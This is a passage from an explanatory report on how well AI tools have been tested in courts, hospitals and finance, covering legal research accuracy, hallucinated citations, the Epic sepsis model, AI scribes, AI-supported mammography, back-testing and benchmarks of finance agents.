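Both agreements date from February 2026. The company told CalMatters that it tests for accuracy and bias but had not yet published the results, and it appears not to have published any since. Los Angeles said it would evaluate the tool every quarter against what it expects of law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis, but did not say how it would score them. Riverside had no set criteria for expansion because it was still finding out whether the tool helped staff.

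A pilot is a sensible way to get missing evidence, and Riverside's is small and cheap. A good pilot would run the tool on motions that judges have already decided, have lawyers grade its memos without knowing who wrote them, and compare its errors with those of research attorneys. A Los Angeles court spokesperson said the testing used decided motions and was separate from live cases. But the contract also allows live testing, and both courts refused to say whether the parties knew about any use of the tool on their cases.

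The Los Angeles contract also includes a plan to test the tool beyond its current users, in criminal, family and probate cases. One possible use is on motions to suppress, where a judge decides whether the prosecution may use a piece of evidence. Court officials say they won't expand its use until they are satisfied that it works.

The pilot's most prominent defender is Lawrence Riff, the supervising judge of the court's civil division. Appellate judge Arthur Gilbert attacked the project in a column titled "The horror! The horror!". In his reply, *No 'Horror' here*, Riff (2026) called the column "more than a little catastrophizing". He wrote that civil filings had risen sharply and that the court was cautiously evaluating a tool that "might, someday" help with first drafts of orders. Riff flatly denied in June that judges were using generative AI to draft orders, according to Daily Journal's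 *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026).

That seems to conflict with what the court's executive officer, David Slayton, told CalMatters. He said judges and their attorneys were using the tool to help draft tentative rulings, which are provisional decisions a judge may issue before a hearing. Perhaps the two men were distinguishing tentative rulings from final orders, or decided motions from pending ones.

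Another critic, the retired judge John Kralik, objected in *Keep humans on the bench* (Kralik, 2026). Riff agreed "100%" with Kralik's headline in *Los Angeles Superior Court* (Riff, 2026) and promised that human judges would always make the decisions. This answers the fear that software will replace judges, but not the fear of one Los Angeles judge, who told CalMatters that courts might "get stuck to that initial analysis". To address that fear, the court would need to publish how often the tool's analysis is wrong and how often judges notice.

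### What tests of legal research tools found

Judges mostly use AI for research, so tests of research tools are the most relevant to their work. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to products on sale in 2024. Among the two dominant legal research companies, Lexis's tool gave false or unsupported answers to 17% of the questions and Westlaw's to 33%. An unsupported answer cites a real source that doesn't back up the claim, so these percentages don't show how often the tools invented cases. GPT-4, a general chatbot of the time, did worse, at 43%.

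Newer tests point the other way. Ho, who worked on the 2024 tests, and Martin describe three comparisons:

- Asked to find every federal crime in the US Code, Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Survey found less than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research, and it made up 121.
- On classifying states' unemployment insurance rules, the Westlaw and Lexis tools did 4% to 39% worse than standard systems that retrieve documents for a language model to read. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall.
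- In August 2026, Ho and Martin asked about open-meeting laws in ten states. Westlaw's tool analysed a pension funding law for Pennsylvania and gave no answer for Tennessee. Claude Fable 5 made mistakes too, but was substantially more accurate and complete on at least seven of the ten.

The August comparison does not show that Westlaw's tools have got worse since 2024. It tested the Jurisdictional Survey, a different product from the one Magesh and colleagues tested, and surveying the law of many states is a different task from answering one question. It also used only one query, graded by two people who argue that courts should have access to general models. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and LexisNexis could help settle the question, but they opted out of other efforts to compare providers.

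Still, general models have improved a great deal at legal analysis and now seem to outperform the legal companies' products on at least some tasks. The best one scores nearly 89% on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, and in a blinded study contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of other professors about 75% of the time. Federal judges, however, favour the legal companies' products. In the Northwestern survey, 38.4% had used Westlaw's AI research tools and 28.6% had used ChatGPT, and the researchers suspected that familiarity and perceived reliability explained the choice. Recent tests support that choice less than the 2024 tests did.

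It is unknown how much the rate of 17% to 33% has fallen. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reviewed the small set of studies on legal AI and found that they measure different tasks in different ways, so their results can't be compared to show a trend. The professors' study, for example, measured which answer experts preferred rather than which was correct.

Software that checks citations doesn't yet solve the problem either. In a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which Williams reviews, the checker that caught the most errors found 83% of them but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. It was good at spotting nonexistent cases but poor at spotting real cases that a brief had misrepresented.

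Omissions are harder to catch than made-up citations. A judge can look up a citation to see whether the case exists, but would have to redo the research to discover that a memo left out the controlling precedent.

Williams reports that when New York's courts approve an AI tool for their staff, they confirm that it is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task. Approval therefore doesn't supply the missing figures on reliability. The courts do bar staff from using general-purpose AI for legal research and writing, because it may invent citations.

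US courts have accepted one older kind of legal AI, technology-assisted review, for more than a decade and on good evidence. In large lawsuits, where each side may have to search millions of documents for the relevant ones, the software does much of the sorting. The evidence comes from tests in which lawyers label a sample by hand, compare their labels with the software's choices, and calculate recall and precision. These tests are easy to run because the set of documents is fixed and a lawyer can judge each one at reasonable cost, neither of which is true of a legal memo.

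### Invented citations

The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI, usually fake citations. Its size is the most quoted number about AI in court. Charlotin's own page counted 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by late November.

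Few of these are mistakes by courts. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) downloaded Charlotin's list in October and counted 1,492 US entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. About 20 named neither, and those included judges, experts and prosecutors. A few entries name both a lawyer and a judge, including a California case in which an appeals court reversed the judgment in May 2026.

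The database therefore records the filings that courts receive, and contains little about the AI they use themselves. The lawyers in it are also mostly from small firms. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers.

The total is not an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. The list omits fake citations that went unnoticed and those that judges noticed but did not write about. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

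Robert reports that cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Some of this decline will probably disappear. Charlotin's list grew by 812 between late May and late November, about 170 more than the quarterly figures suggest for decisions made in those months, so he must still be finding older ones.

If the decline in fake citations holds up, it would mean a falling error rate, because AI use in filings has been rising. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share flagged by an AI detector rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, although fear of sanctions may also have made lawyers check more. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

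### Brazil's courts

Some court systems outside the United States, notably Brazil's, have built AI into their work on a larger scale. Brazil had roughly 80 million pending cases. In a 2023 survey by the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, about two-thirds of courts reported AI projects.

Many of these projects sort cases instead of writing about them. The Supreme Court's Victor, which began in 2018, reads incoming appeals and matches them to legal questions the court has already identified as important. The court reported that Victor took five seconds to do a job that took staff 44 minutes. As with Maven, the speed doesn't show how often the software misclassifies an appeal.

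Sorting is easier to test than legal writing, because staff can label a sample of appeals and count the mismatches, as lawyers do with documents. Brazil's courts have since begun using AI for harder tasks. In December 2024 the Supreme Court introduced MARIA, a generative system that helps draft summaries and reports on cases. Brazil had already had an embarrassment like the American one. In 2023 the National Council of Justice investigated a federal judge over a ruling that cited nonexistent precedents generated by ChatGPT.

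## How far have hospitals gone, and what did tests of their tools find?

Hospitals have better evidence about their AI than militaries or courts do, because they record what happens to each patient and researchers can check whether a warning was right. But the evidence varies widely between tools. Outside researchers have repeatedly tested a popular sepsis alarm, though only after hundreds of hospitals had installed it. Trials of AI scribes have mostly measured how much time doctors save. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, with more than 100,000 women, counted the cancers that screening missed.

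### Predictive models in the patient record

US hospitals' patient-record software often includes models that predict, for example, which patients will deteriorate or miss an appointment. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal report (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), found that 71% of hospitals used such models in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Its definition includes older statistical formulas as well as machine learning. Most hospitals with these models used them to predict risks to inpatients, but billing was the fastest-growing use, rising from 36% of such hospitals in 2023 to 61% in 2024.

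Hospitals' use of predictive models depends heavily on the kind of hospital and who supplies its software. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used these models, compared with 37% of independent ones. The share was 90% among customers of the leading vendor of patient-record software and 50% among customers of other vendors. Many hospitals may therefore have predictive models mainly because the models came with their record software.

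A model can work well in one hospital and badly in the next, so it matters whether hospitals test models on their own patients. A study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota found that, among hospitals that used predictive models in 2023, 61% had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). The hospitals ran these tests on their own data, according to Healthcare Dive.

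The newer federal figure for accuracy testing is 82%, which looks like a leap. But it includes hospitals that had tested only a few of their models:

| Share of hospitals using predictive models that had tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Both studies used the same survey, and Nong's figures nearly match the 2023 figures for "all or most" models. So accuracy testing rose by about eight percentage points in a year, not 21.

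A hospital's chief information officer usually answered the survey. The survey had no questions about when the hospital ran its tests, what they found or whether it switched off any model that did badly. About 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy. Among independent hospitals, 41% had tested all or most of their models, compared with 76% of hospitals in larger systems.

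### How a sepsis alert reaches a doctor

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection, in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, which makes an early-warning system attractive.

Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of hospital record software, offers one called the Epic Sepsis Model. An alert comes about like this:

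1. The software reads the patient's record, including age, laboratory results and medication.
2. Every 15 minutes it calculates a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis.
3. If the score passes a threshold that the hospital has chosen, an alert appears in the record.
4. A nurse or doctor decides whether to examine the patient, order tests, start treatment or dismiss the alert.

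The threshold involves a trade-off. Lowering it catches more patients with sepsis but also interrupts staff more often about patients who don't have it.

### The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Its information sheet reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83%. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

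In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation of the Epic sepsis model, meaning a test by people other than its maker on data from a place where it was not developed. Across nearly 40,000 hospital stays, they found an AUC of 63%, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the standard threshold, the model's recall (which doctors call sensitivity) was 33%, so it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Its precision was 12%, so about seven of every eight patients it flagged did not have sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two Houston emergency departments, cites these recall and precision figures.

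The model flagged nearly one patient in five. Flagging that many patients at random would have caught nearly one in five sepsis cases. The model did better than that, but by less than hospitals would have expected from the information sheet.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the discrepancy to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. The two teams had defined sepsis differently, and he thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients.

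Epic replied that clinicians already recognise many septic patients and that the model is meant to find the others. A spokesperson told TechTarget that, in the Michigan data, the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is a real benefit if staff would have acted on the alerts, but it amounts to about one such patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

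The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on a second Michigan study, of 77,000 patients. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when researchers counted its scores from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests and treatments they had ordered. A hospital that checked only the 87% figure would have concluded that the model was good at giving early warning.

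Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that most need a good alarm.

### The second version did better

Epic released a rebuilt model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published the first external test of it across several health systems almost four years later. By then 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. The study covered 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and scored both versions on the same patients:

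| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before the onset of sepsis | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Precision when set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

This time the results matched the maker's own figure, an AUC of 83% to 86%. The model also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The hospitals that installed version 2 before this test did so without adequate evidence, but they got a clearly better tool than the one they had.

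It still produces a lot of false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching 42% of the total.

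The model's measured rate of false alerts also depends on how researchers count. Most studies judge each hospital stay as a whole, by its highest score. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared this method with checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. In three hospitals near Boston, the same model's AUC was 86% by the first method and 62% by the second, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24.

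Judging the model over whole stays makes it look better, partly because patients without sepsis go home sooner. Half of them left within about five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. But an hourly count matches what a nurse experiences. Muting alerts for eight hours after each alarm, a common remedy for alert fatigue, lowered the AUC to 53%, probably because early false alarms muted later, correct ones.

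The model did better on a similar measure at Wong and colleagues' four health systems, with AUCs of 75% to 85%. Those systems had tuned it on their own patients, which the Boston hospitals had not done. But the Boston hospitals did run it silently, without showing its scores to staff, which is an easy way to find out how a model performs before anyone relies on it.

Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently too, but couldn't because their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Their study also did not measure whether the model saves lives, so these studies do not show whether it benefits patients, even after eight years of use and several good tests of its accuracy.

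### How much doctors use AI scribes

Generative AI arrived in hospitals much later and spread faster. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of US hospitals using Epic's software had adopted an AI scribe by June 2025. If a health system had installed a scribe or was still installing one, the study counted all of its hospitals, so the figure measures access.

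Clinicians can use a tool much less than its availability suggests. Vanderbilt's medical centre gave an AI scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on one day in January 2025. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that about half had used it by the end of March, but that it had contributed to only 20.1% of visit notes. In a survey, 90.9% of respondents said they would be disappointed to lose the scribe, although fewer than a quarter of the clinicians surveyed had answered.

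Among US doctors generally, use of AI scribes rose from 20% in spring 2025 to 29% around the turn of the year, according to a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), a similar share, 28%, used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, according to Becker's *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years* (2026). The AMA survey's headline figure was 81%, but that counted doctors who used AI for anything or, in Becker's wording, were aware of its use in their practice.

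Surveys of whole organisations have the same problem. In 2026, 75% of 120 US health systems used at least one AI application, up from 59% a year earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026). HIT Consultant (2026) cites a Deloitte report in which about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in some areas and only 2% ran it across the whole organisation.

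Hospitals with experience of predictive AI were more likely to adopt generative AI, but those with the most thorough evaluation practices moved more cautiously, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

### Do scribes save time?

AI scribes save doctors some time, though less than the enthusiasm for them suggests. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors to use a scribe called Nabla, use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or work as usual for two months. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. Those with DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be chance. Doctors who had a scribe used it in only about 30% of visits, so the saving on those visits may have been considerably larger than the average.

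Both groups reported less burnout. Scores on three questionnaires improved by 7% to 10% of each scale's range with DAX, and by similar or slightly smaller amounts with Nabla. DAX users reported as much relief as Nabla users, which is odd because DAX saved hardly any time. Perhaps a scribe makes visits less tiring even when it doesn't make them shorter, or perhaps doctors rated their work more kindly because they knew they had a new tool. The trial can't separate these explanations because doctors always know when they are using a scribe.

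A Wisconsin trial gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe in three waves, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day and that exhaustion also fell. At Duke University, 160 volunteers tried two products in turn (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, *Comparing ambient scribes*, 2026). Burnout scores fell with both, but the amount of work clinicians took home hardly changed.

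Studies with weaker designs tend to find larger effects. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians for 30 days and found that the share with burnout dropped from 51.9% to 38.8%. It had no control group, so part of the drop may come from novelty or from the kind of people who sign up for a pilot. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a much larger, non-randomised study of scribe users. It quotes the senior author, who thought the modest time savings were unlikely to explain all of the change in burnout that earlier studies had found. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pooled such studies, rated the certainty of the evidence for time savings as low.

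### Are the notes correct?

Most of these trials measured convenience, so a scribe that wrote notes faster but made more mistakes could still do well in them. The Wisconsin trial did report no loss of note quality. The trial of Nabla and DAX assessed accuracy by surveying doctors, who said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", but they could report only the errors they noticed.

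Ontario checked the notes directly in its tests before approval, and all 20 AI scribes made errors. Some recorded the wrong drugs, nine invented information about the patient, and 17 left out key details, according to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*.

In April 2026, a study led by the US Veterans Health Administration compared AI notes with human ones, which Ontario's tests had not done. The researchers recorded five simulated visits and had 11 AI scribes and three clinicians write up each recording. Six raters scored each note without knowing who or what had written it, according to NEJM Clinician. The AI notes scored worse, by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale (epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026)). They were especially weak on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, UW Medicine (2026) reports.

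This is the best comparison so far, but it probably overstates the gap in a real clinic. Several recordings were made deliberately difficult with accents, background noise or masks. The clinicians worked from a recording with no patient waiting, so their notes may have been better than usual. And the raters scored the scribes' raw drafts, which a doctor is supposed to correct.

Error rates per sentence sound much more reassuring. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%, and 44% of the inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment. But a note has many sentences. If a note has 30 and errors are independent, the chance that it contains at least one invention is

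$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{30} \approx 36\%$$

and the chance of at least one serious invention is about 18%. In practice errors probably cluster in difficult visits, so fewer notes would be affected, but some would contain several errors. The rates are also averages over 18 experimental set-ups, and a good product should beat them.

Doctors interviewed by JMIR after the Ontario audit said that AI scribes' notes are accurate once a physician has reviewed them. That may be right, but other studies have found that AI can mislead the clinicians who check it. A hospital could test the claim by keeping the drafts and comparing a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 doctors rated the drafts of 356 of the 7,545 notes they had written with a scribe, checking for inventions, omissions and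 possible harm.

### Asking AI clinical questions

Doctors also use AI to look things up. In the AMA's *Physician AI sentiment report*, nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024. Fewer used it for visit notes, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis.

Published tests of clinical question-answering services, as doctors use them, are much harder to find than trials of AI scribes. Studies of lay people asking chatbots for medical advice don't show how well these services work for doctors, who ask different questions and can recognise some wrong answers. Omissions, such as a missing newer guideline, are hard to spot, as they are in legal research. The services could also help a lot, since busy doctors often rely on memory without them. A useful test would therefore compare doctors who have the service with doctors who have the same few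 minutes and their usual references.

### Authorised devices

In the United States, software that diagnoses disease from a scan usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026. At the end of 2025, 76% of the devices were for radiology. None of the listed devices uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). AI scribes have therefore spread without FDA authorisation, which note-writing software generally doesn't need.

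Authorisation is weaker evidence than it sounds. When the list had 1,247 devices, 96% of them had been authorised through a route called 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which often doesn't require a clinical trial.

The number of devices that have been through a randomised trial is hard to determine. IntuitionLabs cites an audit of 691 devices that found incomplete reporting of study designs, sample sizes, randomised trials and effects on patients, so a device may have had a trial that its public summary doesn't mention. Recalls are also an incomplete guide to reliability, because they capture only faults that someone noticed and reported. A scan reader that misses a few more tumours than its rivals might never be recalled.

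### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Researchers ran a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, called MASAI, before recommending it for routine use. An older generation of mammography software had spread through US clinics without such a trial, helped by insurance payments. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, AI helped radiologists detect cancers and sorted the mammograms into those needing one reader and those needing two, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

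A screening method that finds more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). They found 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026).

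ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction. In absolute numbers it is about 82 cancers against 93, and a difference of 11 could easily be luck. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse than two radiologists, and it did show that. Other results favoured AI more clearly. It raised the share of cancers caught at screening above the control group's 73.8%, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear, as epocrates reports. Radiologists also had fewer scans to read.

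The full results appeared in January 2026, nearly five years after the first women joined. Even then, Gommers and colleagues wrote only that AI-supported screening "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice". Some of that time was unavoidable, because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. The Epic Sepsis Model, by contrast, was in hundreds of hospitals within about three years of its release. In its first large external test, it had an AUC of 63%.

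If AI does catch more cancers, waiting for evidence also did harm, because women screened without it in the meantime had a higher chance of a late diagnosis, and clinics short of radiologists did double readings they could have avoided. Countries where a single radiologist reads each mammogram have a further reason to run their own tests, because MASAI compared AI-supported screening with readings by two radiologists.

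## How far has finance gone, and why does its record differ?

In the Swedish breast-screening trial, researchers had to wait up to two years to find out which cancers screening had missed. A card company usually learns within weeks that a payment was fraudulent, because the cardholder complains. A trading firm may know within seconds whether a price moved as its software forecast. This quick feedback has made finance's older AI easy to test. Its language models and agents are harder to test, and so far firms have mostly kept them away from decisions that move money.

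### Testing a model on the past

For decades, banks have used statistical scores to decide who gets credit. A credit score turns facts about a borrower, such as missed payments and existing debts, into an estimate of the risk that they won't repay. Fraud filters estimate the risk that a card payment is fraudulent in the moment before the bank approves it, and trading programs forecast prices and place orders.

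All of these systems make forecasts that turn out right or wrong, and firms record the outcomes anyway for their accounts. This allows back-testing, which means testing a model on past events as if they had not happened yet. For a credit score it goes like this:

1. Choose a date in the past, say January 2023, and set aside all records from after it.
2. Build the model using only the earlier records.
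3. Have the model estimate the risk of default for each person who took out a loan in early 2023.
4. Check who had defaulted by the end of 2024. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 5% risk, about 5% of them should have defaulted.
5. Move the date forward and repeat.

Banks test their estimates of trading losses in a similar way. Each day, a bank uses a model to estimate a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three times in 250 trading days (roughly a year). The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced a rule for this test in 1996. A bank passes if it exceeds the estimate on no more than four of those days. Five to nine days can increase the capital it must hold, and at ten or more, regulators presume that the model is wrong.

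A year of data still leaves room for luck. If bad days are independent, the chance that a correct model has five or more of them is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{250}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{250-k}\approx 11\%$$

A bad model, one whose figure the bank's losses exceed on 3% of days, still has about a 13% chance of passing. But the test takes very little work, because nobody has to label images or compare medical notes with recordings. The bank also gets a new result every trading day.

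The main weakness of back-testing is that the future may not resemble the period in the records. In August 2007, as the financial crisis was beginning, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. On a bell curve, even one such day should not happen in the lifetime of the universe. More likely, the models were wrong because their estimates of how much prices move were based on calmer years.

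### Most firms have agents, but few give them much authority

The best recent figures on newer AI come from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results, published in October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warned that the surveys differed in who responded and what they covered, so the trend is only approximate.

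Of these firms, 105 completed the full survey, which had detailed questions about AI agents. In this group, 80% had deployed agents, and some firms had more than one kind:

| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

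Two percent of 105 firms is about two firms. The 80% doesn't show how deeply firms rely on agents either, since the most common agents were for coding and general office work. Only 16% of firms used agents to send automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% used agents or planned to within a year for any of the most sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

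Large investment firms are cautious too. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Financial Times report. The industry has traded by algorithm for years, so "AI" here presumably means language models and agents.

The firms in the regulators' survey are also not typical. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a different survey, from early 2025, in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Small firms probably account for much of the difference, because across the economy they were less than half as likely as larger ones to have adopted AI. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a global survey, reports that about 80% of financial firms were adopting AI and more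 than half were experimenting with agents, but only about 21% had moved beyond piloting them.

Many uses of AI are also minor. In the earlier British survey, firms rated 62% of their uses as low in importance and 16% as high, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

Firms increasingly buy their most important AI systems from outside suppliers. In 2026 suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly important, up from 35% two years earlier, and 39% of all AI systems. Buying AI makes it harder to check. In 2024, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* attributes the partial understanding mainly to bought models, which firms find harder to understand than their own.

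凤凰网 reports that by 2026 only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. The information sheet for the first Epic Sepsis Model was such an assurance, and in outside tests, the model was later much less accurate than the sheet had stated.

### How well do language models do financial work?

Back-testing is difficult with language models. Text from 2025 probably covers what happened to share prices in 2024, so asking a model trained on it to "forecast" 2024 partly tests recall. Much of what firms use these models for, such as summarising contracts, isn't forecasting. To test those uses, someone has to write questions and grade the answers, as in tests of legal research tools.

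*Finance Agent v2*, a test from the evaluation company Vals AI, gives agents questions about public companies at the level of a second- or third-year investment bank analyst. The agent can search company filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator, and it has two hours for each question. Three language models grade the answers against a list of checks. An answer that fails an essential check gets no credit, while one that fails a minor check loses part of its credit. The published scores are averages over three runs.

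In June 2026 the top model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 57.9%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 56.3%. No model passed every check on more than 46% of the questions. The best scores depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Analysing earnings, or answering general questions about filings | Above 70% |
| Tracking changes in what companies disclose, or explaining share price moves | Mid-60s |
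| Adjusting accounts, or comparing similar companies | 45–50% |
| Building financial models, or analysing the prices paid in past takeovers | Low 20s |

By the end of August the top overall score was 60.6%, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a buyer's guide from a company in the business. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later, in November, so the best current score is probably higher.

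Scores from older versions of the test can't be compared with scores from the new one. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 got 48.3% on the first version, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 64.4% on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* in May 2026. The top score then fell because the new version has harder questions and stricter marking.

Some of the failures are also debatable. One question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. A model answered that Centene owed nothing when judged as a single company, but paid rebates in particular states, where the legal thresholds apply. It lost marks for not saying that Centene owed no rebate in either year, though an analyst's boss might have preferred the model's answer.

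These scores have no human baseline, so they don't show whether an agent is worse than an analyst. Deep FinResearch Bench, which grades whole research reports on a four-point quality scale, does compare the two. Professional analysts averaged 2.84 and the best AI averaged 2.31, according to AllMind. Analysts were still ahead in August, though an average quality score doesn't show how many reports contained a wrong number.

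A language model's good score may not carry over to a product built on it, and AllMind warns buyers that no public finance benchmark provides a single score they can rely on. A bank could learn more by testing the product on questions its own analysts answered last year and comparing its errors with theirs, as long as the answers aren't public.

### How banks check their models

Banks call their procedures for checking models model risk management. In a large bank it works roughly like this:

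1. The bank keeps an inventory of its models, with the purpose and owner of each, and ranks them by how much damage an error could do.
2. Before anyone relies on an important model, people who did not build it check its data, its assumptions and its back-tests. This is called independent validation.
3. Once the model is in use, staff keep comparing its forecasts with what happens and watch for changes in the market or the customers.
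4. If the model does badly, the validators can limit its use, send it back for repair or block it.

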